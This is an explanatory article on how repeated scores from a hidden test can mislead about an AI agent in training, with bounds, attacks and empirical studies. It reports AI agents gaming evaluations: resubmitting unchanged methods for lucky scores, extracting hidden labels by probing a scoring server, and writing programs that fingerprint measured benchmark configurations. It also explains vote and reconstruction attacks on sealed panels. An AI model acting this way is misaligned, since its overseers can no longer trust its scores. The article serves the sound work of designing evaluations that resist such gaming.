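# Releasing results from a sealed evaluation to an agent in training

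## What is sealed, what is released, and why release anything

A sealed evaluation is a test whose items stay hidden from the system that takes it. School exams and most machine-learning competitions work this way. Keeping the items hidden is harder when the system changes between attempts, because whoever is improving it wants to see each result, which helps with the next attempt. But each result also reveals a little about the hidden items, and after enough results a high score may reflect those items more than general ability.

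### The parts of a sealed evaluation

Developers usually split their examples at random into training data and a held-out test set, or holdout. An algorithm adjusts a model until it does well on the training data. The model may do so simply by memorising, so the developers score the finished model on the holdout. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that this score is a valid estimate of the model's accuracy on the whole population because the model is independent of the held-out examples. It adds that in practice people rarely use a holdout only once.

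The *agent* is the system that adapts to the released results. It may be a model in training or a program that proposes models, prompts or code. *Development data* are items the agent may study freely. The operator, who runs the test, wants to measure performance on a population of tasks called the *audit distribution*, Q. Nobody can run a model on the whole population, so the operator draws n items from Q and hides them. These items are the *audit panel*.

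Every model now has two scores. Its true score is its average result over Q, which nobody observes. Its panel score is its average over the n hidden items. The *overfit gap* is how much better a submission looks on the panel than it is on Q. (Names vary between authors. The "holdout" of Dwork and colleagues is a panel in this sense, and in several of the newer papers the "validation set" is.)

A *release mechanism* is the rule that turns a submission, the panel and the history so far into the message the agent receives. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes one that releases a fair amount of information. Its agents, built on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8, train small models to be less deceptive or sycophantic, among other goals. A separate evaluator scores each trained model and sends back an aggregate score,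 a score for each of three to five benchmarks, and a pass/fail verdict on whether the model lost general capability. A *gate* releases much less, returning only whether the operator accepted a proposed change.

The *transcript* is the full sequence of messages released during a run. A submission is *adaptive* if it depends on results released earlier. A *release budget* is a limit, fixed in advance, on how many results or bits the panel may release.

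### Why not release nothing?

The safest mechanism is to release nothing. *FML-bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do machine-learning research, does this with its final test. When an agent has used up its steps, the framework runs one held-out evaluation on the codebase with the best validation result and returns nothing from it to the agent. This gives a clean final measurement, but it comes too late to correct anything. The agent still receives validation metrics throughout the search, so the question of what repeated results reveal applies to the validation set instead.

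Tests that an agent writes for itself can be an unreliable guide to its progress. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied such tests with seven language models and five Atari games. Over ten rounds, each model rewrote a game-playing program and its tests, while the experimenters scored the program on an evaluation the model never saw. All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, but 15 scored below the random-play reference in the hidden evaluation. GPT-5.5's Pong program had a perfect score on its own tests but lost by 21 points in the hidden evaluation, the worst result the game allows.

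The hidden evaluation also changed the games' dynamics in ways the models could not observe, so some of the shortfall comes from conditions they could not have prepared for. Still, an agent cannot use its own test to guide improvement if that test gives a score of 1.00 when the hidden evaluation gives the worst possible result. The agent needs some evidence from outside, which the operator keeps in the panel.

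### What "sealed" means

*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) defines "sealed" in a way that allows a release channel. An audit distribution is sealed if it is fixed independently of the agent's training history and the agent cannot select, distort or inspect it except through the permitted release mechanism. The paper uses this in a scheme that rewards an agent for audited improvement, but the definition works for any sealed test.

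Selecting would mean steering the test towards easy tasks, and distorting would mean changing the tasks or their scoring. The definition rules out both, as well as inspection by any route other than the mechanism. It doesn't restrict the mechanism itself, so taken literally, it would permit one that printed every item on request. The definition therefore shows where to look for leaks but doesn't quantify them. Mittal and Gupta also note that a finite panel that the operator keeps reusing does not automatically inherit the protection of the distribution behind it.

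### Three things a release can endanger

An operator who releases results may make the score inaccurate, reveal the test items, or reveal what kind of thing the panel tests, and each of these can happen without the others.

A score can become false even if the agent learns none of the test items. Some of the agents that Chen and colleagues monitored resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score from random variation in the scorer. If the operator keeps the best of ten such scores, the method will appear to have improved when it hasn't changed. The monitoring caught cheating of any kind in 2.4% of 1,601 agent trajectories, which the experimenters excluded. More systematic exploitation does more harm. In a deliberately hostile test, Mittal and Gupta let an attacker request 8,000 exact scores from a panel of 200 items. Apparent progress on the panel exceeded progress on fresh items by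 an average of 3.24 in log-loss, compared with their threshold of 1.64 for honest measurement error. The gap exceeded that threshold in all 20 runs.

Test answers can leak even when the operator has removed them from the agent's environment. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues stripped all labels from their research agents' sandboxes. The agents sent predictions to a remote server, which returned only a score and placed no limit on submissions. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, one agent still extracted test labels by systematically trying different answers and watching the server's response. Wen and colleagues report that caps on submissions suppressed such tricks only when they were very tight, at around ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work. Under looser caps, the agents budgeted their submissions more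 carefully.

The operator can also reveal or withhold the kind of test. Chen and colleagues named the scored benchmarks in their agents' briefing but showed no examples from them, reasoning that a benchmark's name does not reveal its test set. The name does not reveal the items, but it was enough for some agents to build training data that imitated the benchmark. Such an agent may well raise its true score on Q, so the score is accurate. But if the operator meant Q to represent something broader, such as deception in general rather than deception in one question format, the score is now a weaker measure of it. As a precaution, the experimenters kept one more benchmark that the briefing never mentions.

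*MetaShare* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) goes further in hiding the subject of the test, though only from an adviser. The adviser is a language model that the system periodically asks which kinds of change a self-improving agent has neglected. It receives a digest of past changes and their effects on the score, with task identifiers and benchmark names removed. A filter then scans its advice for the same terms before the agent sees it. If the filter finds one, the adviser gets one more try. If that also fails, the system discards the advice.

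### How well 5,000 items measure a model

Of these three losses, the loss of a true score has the most developed mathematics. For example, suppose the panel holds 5,000 pass/fail tasks, the agent can make up to 50 submissions, and the operator wants 95% confidence in what the scores show. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses these settings to illustrate its error bounds.

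Begin with a single model that someone chose before the operator drew the panel. Each hidden task is then like one toss of a biased coin, where the chance of heads is the model's true score. The panel score is the share of heads in 5,000 tosses. *Hoeffding's inequality* covers any average of n independent results that lie between 0 and 1, and it limits the chance that the average strays from its true value by more than a margin ε:

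Pr( |panel score − true score| > ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

The operator accepts a 5% chance of error, so set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √( ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 5,000) ) ≈ 0.0192

The margin is about 1.9 percentage points, or 96 tasks out of 5,000. If the model passes 70% of the panel, the operator can be 95% confident that its true score lies between 68.1% and 71.9%. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes 20,000 tasks. The inequality is conservative. For a model that passes about half the tasks, the normal approximation gives a margin of 1.4 points. Bertran and colleagues use a sharper bound that cuts the margin by up to half for models whose accuracy is far from 50%.

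Now take 50 models, all chosen before the operator drew the panel. Each has its own small chance of an unlucky reading, and the operator wants all 50 readings to be good at once. The *union bound* handles this: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. To keep the sum at 5%, allow each model 0.1%. For k models fixed in advance, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, write the combined bound as 2k·exp(−2ε²n), and with k = 50 it gives

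ε = √( ln(2 × 50/0.05) / (2 × 5,000) ) ≈ 0.0276

or about 2.8 points. Fifty models cost less than one extra point over a single model, because k enters only through its logarithm. A million models fixed in advance would need a margin of only 4.2 points. The guarantee also survives picking the winner. With 95% confidence every one of the 50 panel scores is within 2.8 points of the truth, so the highest one is too.

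The same bookkeeping explains why Bertran and colleagues give a margin of 2.4 points for the first model in a run, while the calculation above gives 1.9. They planned to report up to seven successive best models, so they divided the 5% chance of error by seven.

### Why these margins fail for an adaptive agent

Both calculations are valid only if every model is fixed independently of the panel. An agent that reads its results breaks that condition at its second submission. In Blum and Hardt's formal account, each new model is a function of all the earlier models and their scores, which depend on the hidden items, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to the new model.

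Suppose the first submission passes 3,500 of the 5,000 tasks and a small edit raises the count to 3,530. Part of the gain may be real, and part may be luck, because the edit happens to suit a few dozen of these tasks and would do nothing for another 5,000. The agent cannot tell the two apart, so it keeps the edit and builds on it. Each round favours edits that suit this particular panel. By the fiftieth submission, the agent has chosen its model partly by scores on the same tasks that are supposed to measure it, so the coin-toss picture no longer fits.

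The union bound has to cover every model that the agent could have submitted, not just the 50 it does submit, because the agent chooses its submissions partly from earlier scores on the hidden items. The first submission has 5,001 possible scores, from 0 passes to 5,000, and the agent may have a different second model ready for each. For the third submission there may be 5,001 × 5,001 candidates, about 25 million.

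The quantity to control is therefore the *uniform deviation*, the largest difference between panel score and true score over all the models the agent could reach. When it is small, adaptivity does no harm, because the panel score is accurate for whichever model the agent reaches. Mittal and Gupta bound it with the same two tools, replacing k with the number of reachable models. They also note that if the agent can reach models rich enough to memorise the panel, the bound becomes too wide to guarantee anything. The scores could still be accurate in that case, but the argument for the 2.8 points no longer holds.

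### Where the problem comes from

Statisticians knew a version of this problem long before there were agents. In a 1983 simulation recalled by Dwork and colleagues, Freedman selected the variables that looked significant in a dataset, ran a regression on them with the same data, and found significant relationships where none existed. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), by Dwork and colleagues, began the formal study of adaptive reuse. Their 2015 paper applied the results to holdouts, with a method that answers repeated queries while adding noise. The same year, Blum and Hardt proposed that competition leaderboards release a new score only when it clearly beats the best so far.

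In those papers the adaptive party was mostly a person, either a data analyst or a competitor on the competition site Kaggle. In the 2026 work it is a program that revises itself or other models. Aaron Roth co-wrote both the 2015 holdout paper and the 2026 paper by Bertran and colleagues. Guo and colleagues put a gate in front of agents that rewrite their own code. In the experiment in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), three procedures produced 288 candidate changes to an agent, and the experimenters scored the valid ones on audit tasks that neither generation nor validation could use. Many candidates met the target on the audit tasks, but only two passed validation and entered the agent. Each of the experiment's four settings had 56 audit tasks. By Hoeffding's inequality, 56 pass/fail tasks place the true score of a single fixed model only to within 18 points,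 and the paper limits its claim of improvement to that fixed set of tasks.

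## How repeated scores give the hidden test away

An agent that reads its scores can end up with a panel score far outside the 2.8-point margin that covers 50 models fixed in advance. Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with predictors that guess at random. Their procedure requires no knowledge of the subject, and it produces a model that scores well on the panel but is useless on any other question.

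### A vote among random guessers

Suppose the 5,000 hidden tasks are yes/no questions. The agent builds 500 guessers, each of which assigns a random yes or no to every possible question, so each has a true score of about 50%. The operator scores all 500 on the panel and releases the scores.

Luck makes these scores differ slightly. The number of correct answers has a standard deviation of about 35 out of 5,000, or 0.7 percentage points, and the luckiest of the 500 guessers will score about 52%. The agent keeps the roughly 250 guessers that scored above 50%. It then submits one last model, which answers every question by a majority vote of those guessers.

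That model scores about 57% on the panel. If the agent also uses the below-chance guessers, with their answers reversed, the score rises to about 60%, or 3,000 correct answers. On fresh questions the model is right half the time, because the votes there are random. An operator who applied the 1.9-point margin for a single model would put its true score at 58% or more, at least eight points too high.

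The agent fixed all the guessers before it saw any result, so the union bound applies, and with 95% confidence all 500 released scores are within 3.1 points of the truth. Only the final vote depends on the scores. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya and Suresh, 2019) shows that this one adaptive step is enough to overfit the test. Its strategies, which are optimal up to logarithmic factors, fix every scored submission in advance and use the scores only to build the final prediction. An operator watching for submissions that depend on earlier scores would therefore find none until the last one.

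Blum and Hardt ran the demonstration on 12,000 random labels, and a simulated leaderboard computed its scores from 4,000 of them. The final vote did far better than chance on those 4,000 and stayed at chance on the other 8,000. The competitor did not need to know which labels the leaderboard used.

### Where the square root comes from

The gain has a simple derivation. A random guesser's score on n questions has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). A guesser on the lucky side of 50% is, on average, √(2/π) or about 0.8 standard deviations above it. Its average edge is therefore

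e = 1/√(2πn)

For n = 5,000, this is 0.56 points, or 28 questions. The lucky answers could be anywhere on the panel, so such a guesser has a 50.56% chance of being right on any one hidden question. A guesser whose answers are reversed has the same edge.

Now let k guessers vote on one hidden question. On average the correct votes exceed half by k·e, while the random scatter in the vote count is √k/2. The edge grows in proportion to k and the scatter only in proportion to √k, so the edge gradually wins. Their ratio is

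2e√k = √(2k/(πn))

With k = 500 and n = 5,000 the ratio is 0.252. The average vote therefore lies about a quarter of a standard deviation on the correct side, and a normal distribution puts the chance of a correct majority at 60.0%. For small ratios, the formula simplifies to

gain ≈ (1/π)·√(k/n)

This gives a gain of 10 points for the 500 guessers. If the agent keeps only the above-chance half, it has k/2 votes and the gain shrinks by a factor of √2, to 7 points.

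By contrast, the union bound's margin for models fixed in advance grows only with √(log k / n). The table compares the two for a panel of 5,000, using the version of the vote that reverses the below-chance guessers. The vote's true score is 50% in every row.

| Scores released (k) | 95% margin for k models fixed in advance | Panel score of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.8 points | 53.2% |
| 500 | 3.1 points | 60.0% |
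| 2,000 | 3.4 points | 69.3% |
| 5,000 | 3.5 points | 78.8% |

An operator who scored only models fixed in advance would need a 10-point margin only after scoring about 7 × 10⁴¹ of them, whereas the agent produces a 10-point error with 500 scores and a vote.

With 50 submissions, the budget in the running example, the vote gains about 3.2 points, slightly more than the margin for fixed models. The vote is a crude strategy, and others do better. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, weight each guesser by how well it scored. By the same arithmetic, that would lift the 60% in the 500-score example to about 62%. But they prove that on yes/no questions the gain from any strategy grows no faster than √(k/n), up to a logarithmic factor.

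When models are fixed in advance, the error in their scores grows slowly with the number of models, but an operator can't ignore it. Blum and Hardt prove that even then, no way of estimating the scores of k models on n test examples can avoid an error of order √(log k / n) in the worst case. Opoku and Banahene (2026) illustrate the problem in *AuditLock*, a protocol for auditing synthetic versions of confidential data files. With 1,000 audit records, a margin wide enough for one candidate held in 99.5% of trials with one candidate, but it covered all the candidates at once in only 49.4% of trials with 100 independent candidates and 0.1% with 1,000.

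### What carries over to real models

Developers don't submit random guessers, but they commonly combine the models that happened to score well, which can bias a holdout without anyone intending it. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) notes that a strategy resembling the selective ensembling of k models can produce a bias as large as √(k/n).

The size of the effect depends on how many tasks are open to guessing. Suppose an agent has two versions of a model that are equally good overall. They give the same result on 4,000 panel tasks, and on each of the other 1,000, exactly one version passes. The agent submits 500 arbitrary mixtures of the two, then builds a final mixture by the same kind of vote. With n = 1,000, the formula gives a pass rate of about 71% on the disputed tasks, compared with 50% by chance. That adds 214 passes, or 4.3 points on the whole panel, without changing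 the true score.

Repeated scores also reveal the test more slowly when each question has more possible answers. With m equally likely answers per question, Feldman and colleagues showed that k scores on n questions can yield a gain of at most roughly √(k/(mn)) while k is small compared with n/m, and Acharya and Suresh found strategies that reach that rate. In this range an agent needs about m times as many scores for the same gain. Feldman and colleagues suggest counting only the hard items in n, and only the labels still plausible for those items in m. They then attacked ImageNet, an image-classification test with 50,000 images and 1,000 labels, using a good model's predictions to narrow the choices. Their best attack gained about 3 points from 5,000 scores, while a vote on 50,000 yes/no questions would gain 10 points from as many scores.

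Open-ended tasks, such as writing a program that must pass a set of checks, are even less like the coin-toss case. Random programs almost never pass, so random guessing produces no useful answers to combine by vote. The leak occurs only on tasks where the agent already has competing solutions and at least one of them works.

### Recovering the hidden labels

The vote uses a slight bias toward the right answer on each task, but it doesn't establish any answer for certain. With enough exact scores, an agent can recover the answers. If it changes a single answer and the score falls by one task, the old answer was right. More generally, each exact score gives one equation in the n hidden labels, and n independent equations determine all of them.

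Dinur and Nissim's *Revealing information while preserving privacy* (2003) introduced this as an attack on databases. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who knows everything about each of the n people in a dataset except one secret bit, and who asks how many people with certain properties have that bit set. Adding noise to the answers does not necessarily protect the bits. If every count is off by up to 5% of n, the attacker can still recover 80% of the bits, but the number of questions needed grows exponentially with n. If the errors are well below √n, the attacker can recover nearly all the bits with a number of questions proportional to n.

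For 5,000 tasks, √n is about 71 tasks, or 1.4 percentage points. Sampling error alone makes any single score uncertain by about that much, so the extra precision that allows fast reconstruction adds little to an estimate of one model's true score. It does help an operator compare two similar models on the same tasks.

Opoku and Banahene apply these results to audits. In Proposition 5, they consider the extreme case of an analyst who has seen the panel and may choose any function to average. The analyst picks one that equals zero on the n panel items and one everywhere else. Its panel average is zero and its population average is one, so only a margin as wide as the full range would cover the error. The proof assumes that no single item has a positive probability in the population. In the running example, the function is a lookup table that passes the 5,000 hidden tasks and fails every other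 task in Q.

A sealed panel does not prevent this, even though the agent never sees the answers. By Proposition 6, an analyst who reads only exact averages can, with overwhelming probability, determine every hidden yes/no label from n randomly constructed questions. The analyst can then build the lookup table from those labels, and the audit will certify it.

In simulations with 400 hidden records, a basic decoder recovered an average of 64% of the labels from 40 answers and 84% from 200. With 400 answers, it recovered every label in every trial. The 40-answer case has the same ratio of answers to items as 500 scores on 5,000 tasks, and its 64% is close to the 60% and 62% from voting. Voting and reconstruction exploit the same leak and differ mostly in how far the agent takes it.

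A decoder that also used the labels' known range needed only about 0.6n scores, where n is the number of tasks. Opoku and Banahene therefore advise treating an audit as used up after it has returned about n/2 full-precision scores to adaptive queries, or 2,500 scores for 5,000 tasks.

They also tested rounded answers on panels of 200 to 800 records. Mild rounding made little difference. With answers rounded to a step of 1/√n on their scale of −1 to 1, exact recovery succeeded in at most one trial in twenty, even after 1.2n answers. The equivalent step on 5,000 tasks would be about 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. Such rounding could keep every individual label uncertain, but it wouldn't stop the vote from inflating the scores. Blum and Hardt prove the √(k/n) growth for scores released to within 1/√n of their exact values, which is 1.4 points on 5,000 tasks.

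### Which premises an ordinary agent meets

Proposition 6 assumes that the analyst knows which items are on the panel, chooses the scoring functions freely, reads the averages at full precision and gets a great many answers. An agent in training may meet only some of these conditions.

**Known items.** In competitions like those Blum and Hardt describe, the test items are public and the organiser withholds only the labels. The research agents of Wen and colleagues, one of which extracted labels, were in a similar position. An agent that hands over a finished model for the operator to run on hidden tasks doesn't know the items, so it can't use the method of Proposition 6 to match recovered labels to particular questions. Its score can still become inflated. The attack by Feldman and colleagues for small numbers of scores works without access to the test items because it applies one rule to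 every question. Acharya and Suresh also extend their strategies to unknown items.

The operator normally fixes the scoring rule, but on yes/no tasks an agent that chooses its answers can in effect choose the scoring function, because each answer determines whether that task adds to the total. An agent that writes its own predictions or programs has this freedom. A model in training that the operator scores at regular checkpoints has much less of it, because each checkpoint closely resembles the last and the checkpoints aren't designed to isolate labels, but whoever picks the best checkpoint is still adapting to the scores.

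**Full precision.** Each task in a set of 5,000 is worth 0.02 percentage points, so any score reported to two decimals, such as 70.60%, gives the exact number of tasks solved and meets this premise. Blum and Hardt report that Kaggle rounded to five decimal places on a scale from 0 to 1, which is finer still.

In the running example, the scores don't give the agent enough information to reconstruct all the labels. Fifty exact scores carry at most about 614 bits, while 5,000 labels as unpredictable as coin tosses contain 5,000 bits. This protection depends on releasing only one total per submission. Separate scores for each benchmark, such as those Chen and colleagues released, give the agent several equations about the labels from each submission. If the operator returns a verdict on every item, an agent that knows the items can learn the answer to every yes/no question from a single submission.

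I would therefore treat full reconstruction as a realistic danger mainly when agents submit predictions on known items without a tight cap on submissions. Score inflation requires far less, so it deserves attention in almost any design that releases numbers.

### What no release mechanism can promise

Coarser answers delay the damage, and two papers from 2014 show limits on how long a better mechanism could stay accurate as the agent keeps asking. Both study *statistical queries*, which are requests for the share of a population that has some yes/no property. A model's true score on pass/fail tasks is one such share. The mechanism holds n items drawn from the population and must answer every query to within a small fixed error of the population value.

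*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proves that no computationally efficient mechanism can accurately answer about n³ adaptive queries on a panel of n items. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowers that number to the order of n². For 5,000 items, n² is 25 million, but the theorem leaves out constant factors, so it gives no exact cut-off. If the queries are not adaptive, plain panel averages stay accurate for a number of queries exponential in n.

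Both results assume that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. "Efficient" means that the mechanism's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of items and the size of each item. The population must also be too varied for n items to come close to covering it, which is easily true of tasks written in ordinary text.

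In the proofs, an analyst who knows the population but not the mechanism's sample reconstructs that sample from the mechanism's answers. The analyst builds queries from a *fingerprinting code*, which publishers can use to trace pirated copies back to the customers who leaked them. Accurate answers can be traced back to the items in the sample in the same way. Encryption, which relies on one-way functions, hides from the mechanism how each query treats items outside its sample. Once the analyst has identified nearly all the items in the sample, it can ask a query on which they misrepresent the population. Hardt and Ullman's analyst uses roughly n² queries per item, or n³ in total, while Steinke and Ullman's code recovers the whole sample with about n².

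Steinke and Ullman also prove a version that needs no cryptographic assumption and applies even to a mechanism with unlimited computing power. It requires each item to be described by about n² bits. With n = 5,000, that is about 3 megabytes per task, far more than a short question needs but conceivable for a task that includes a large body of code.

These theorems show that no efficient mechanism, however it combines rounding and noise, can guarantee accurate answers to an unlimited series of adaptive queries. Steinke and Ullman's result holds even if the mechanism must be accurate on only somewhat more than half of the queries. But the theorems concern the worst case, in which the analyst knows the population and tries to break the mechanism. They don't show that an ordinary training run will fail after 25 million scores, and they have little bearing on a run with only 50 scores.

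These limits also leave considerable room for improvement over exact scores. On a test of 5,000 yes/no questions, 5,000 exact scores are enough for a vote with no predictive value to reach 79%. Efficient mechanisms based on differential privacy, which adds noise to mask the influence of any single item, can answer on the order of n² queries for a test of n questions, close to the proven limit. A mechanism can also avoid the limit by guaranteeing less, as in the leaderboard that Blum and Hardt proposed, which guarantees the accuracy of only the best score so far.

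## How much overfitting happens in practice

The vote among random guessers shows how far repeated scores can mislead in the worst case. Machine-learning researchers have scored model after model on the same public test images for almost a decade. Studies of the best-known tests found much smaller errors than the worst case would produce from that much reuse, but some recent work on AI agents found large ones.

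### New test sets for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They returned to the original image sources and repeated the selection and labelling as closely as they could, then scored a wide range of existing models on the old and new sets.

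Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Such a drop has three possible components:

old score − new score = overfit gap + difference in difficulty + sampling error

Sampling error accounts for only about one point of the drop with test sets of this size. To separate the other two components, Recht and colleagues compared models of different ages. Later models came after more rounds of tuning on the old test, so if tuning had caused the drop, their advantage over earlier models should shrink on new images. Their advantage grew instead, with each point gained on the old test corresponding to 1.69 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 points for ImageNet. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

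Harder images could explain the drop. The team built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs, using different rules for how many crowd workers had to match an image to its label. All three contained correctly labelled images, yet average accuracy ranged from 11.8 points below accuracy on the original test to 2.1 points above it.

Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison would not detect inflation from reuse if it raised every model's score by the same amount. A harder test can also push the slope above one by itself, because a model that already scores 98% on the old test has almost no room to improve there but can still improve on the new one. A small overfitting gap that grew over the years could therefore remain hidden. But the results rule out the severe case, in which gains on the old images bring no gains on new ones.

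### Kaggle's two leaderboards

Kaggle scores each submission on a public test set and a private one. Competitors see the public score during the contest, and the private score decides the final ranking. When both sets come from the same pool, they differ in difficulty only by chance. *A meta-analysis of overfitting in machine learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the public and private rankings in over one hundred competitions. Bertran and colleagues summarise the study as finding little evidence of substantial overfitting.

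Blum and Hardt examined one contest, on predicting photo quality, with 1,785 submissions and 3,600 public test items. On a yes/no test of that size, a vote among 1,785 random guessers would gain about 21 points. The 50 submissions with the best private scores did slightly worse on the public set than on the private one. However, choosing them by private score biases the comparison towards showing little overfitting, because it favours submissions that were lucky on the private set.

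*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that public and private scores generally move in parallel, but with considerable variance, and it shows large gaps in several competitions. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on Kaggle competitions, reports that submissions sometimes overfit the public leaderboard, so it grades agents against the private one. An operator with a single panel can't assume that the panel will behave like the average competition.

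### Why the errors stayed small

One explanation is that researchers submit models that behave alike. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. Two models agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. On average, pairs agreed on 85% of images, whereas models with independent errors would be expected to agree on 62%. When one model scores too high or too low on a test by chance, similar models usually do too, so the union bound overestimates the chance that at least one of their scores is misleading.

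The direct benefit of similarity between models is modest. For a margin of one point on 50,000 images, the ordinary bound covers about 257,000 models fixed in advance, and accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold. But in the running example, counting the 50 models as a quarter as many would shrink the margin only from 2.8 points to about 2.5.

Similarity limits an adaptive agent more strongly, because the agent can gain only on tasks where its candidates differ. In an automated search for image-recognition models, Mania and colleagues found that pairs of models agreed 97.5% of the time on average. Two equally good models with that much agreement would differ on 125 of the 5,000 panel tasks. Even if the agent learned which model was right on each of those tasks, combining the two would gain it only about 62 tasks, or 1.25 percentage points. A larger collection of models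 may differ on more tasks, so the limit is looser for a long search.

Feldman and colleagues found that tests with many classes are harder to overfit, which should protect ImageNet, with its 1,000 labels, far more than CIFAR-10. Yet Recht and colleagues found no more adaptive overfitting on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, even though researchers had probably tuned more heavily on CIFAR-10. The number of classes therefore can't be the whole explanation.

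*Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) gives an explanation based instead on how analysts behave. It models analysts who give more weight to recent results or stay anchored to earlier ones, a middle case between choosing every model in advance and adapting without limit. The vote among guessers requires every guesser's score, so an analyst who forgets old results can't carry it out. This explanation may apply less well to AI agents, since the ones that Bertran and colleagues studied had instructions to log the result of every experiment in a table.

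Another explanation is based on how briefly a successful model can be described. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), Arora and Zhang imagine a referee who knows the field but nothing that could have leaked from the test. The less information this referee needs to rebuild the model, the less the model can have absorbed from the test. If b bits are enough, the description can specify at most 2ᵇ models, and a union bound over all of them limits the likely overfitting.

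### Can a fresh agent reproduce the result from a few words?

Bertran and colleagues tested this idea with research agents. Agents are easier to study than people because an experimenter can start a new one with no memory of the earlier work. The experiment used eight machine-learning tasks, including image classification, language modelling and income prediction from census records. An "explorer" agent, running on Claude Opus, trained models for up to several hundred rounds and after each round saw only a score on a hidden validation set. Whenever the explorer beat its best score, a second agent summarized its strategy in a short prompt. A third agent, the "reproducer", received the prompt and the training data, but no validation data, code or history.

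Given a prompt of only 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation result at 38 of 41 record-setting checkpoints. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the prompt left out details that mattered. With an empty prompt, the reproducer did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the short prompts carried information. The explorer's scores on a holdout set it never saw also stayed close to its validation scores on all eight tasks.

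The holdout is the stronger evidence of the two. With a 5% relative tolerance, a model with 94% accuracy can lose 4.7 points and still count as reproduced. That is more than the 3.2 points the vote gains from 50 scores in the running example. The theoretical guarantee is weaker still. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound for 32-token prompts and 5,000 hidden items has a margin of almost 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, including nonsense.

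A separate stress test made overfitting easy. The experimenters let the explorers read the validation items and their labels, and told them to maximise only the validation score. They also shrank the validation set for five of the eight tasks, in one case from 5,000 images to 200, and used noisy labels in two. The explorers trained on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result.

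Reproduction from a short prompt, this time of 128 tokens, failed at all 38 of those checkpoints and at six of the other 64. A failure is therefore a useful warning sign of gross overfitting, but it doesn't prove that overfitting occurred. In the ordinary runs, all three failures came from prompts that were too short. The stress test also provides little evidence about leaks through scores, because the agents could see the answers.

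### Programs that recognise the benchmark

Models can overfit severely without being told to maximise the score. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three language models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, write graphics processor programs for 22 tasks from scientific computing and cryptography. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, a model proposed a new version, and the system kept it if it ran faster on a few measured configurations, such as particular problem sizes. The model saw separate results for each configuration. After the search, Gallego measured the final program once on a configuration the search had never run.

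Of 53 programs that had become at least 5% faster on the measured configurations, 16 failed to carry the gain over to the new configuration. Gallego traced nine of these failures to what he calls fingerprinting, in which the program runs well-tuned code for the measured configurations and neglected code for the rest. One program by Opus checked for the setting that all the measured configurations shared. It ran 8.14 times as fast as the starting program on those configurations, but 0.90 times as fast on the new one. Two other programs gave wrong results on the new configuration, and three relied on strategies that suited only the measured data. The remaining two failures were harmless, because the new configuration left no room for a speed-up.

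The count of 16 leaves out four cases of fingerprinting. Three task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and four programs passed the final check with code written specially for it. Adding these four and removing the two harmless cases gives 18 of 53, or 34%. When Gallego reran the three tasks without the disclosure, all four special cases disappeared. One program's speed on the held-out configuration fell from 2.31 times the original's to 0.68 times.

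These rates reflect more than the overfit gap. The held-out configuration often differed in kind from the measured ones, for example by using a different modulus, so some of the shortfall resembles the difference in difficulty between the old and new ImageNet tests. But the task descriptions specified code that worked across configurations, and the search rewarded code that did not. The study used one chip and one run for each combination of model and task. When Gallego repeated three of the runs, one produced a similar slowdown through a different fingerprint, and another did not reproduce the original speed-up.

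### What self-improvement studies report

Most studies of self-improving systems give readers little chance to see such failures. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 114 studies of systems that propose and keep changes to an AI system. Of the 90 that described their own system as recursive self-improvement, 60% tested the final system on tasks that had not been used to select it, and 22% audited two or more reruns of the whole process. An AI assistant did much of the classification. In a random sample that people also classified, the shares were lower, at 45% and 14%.

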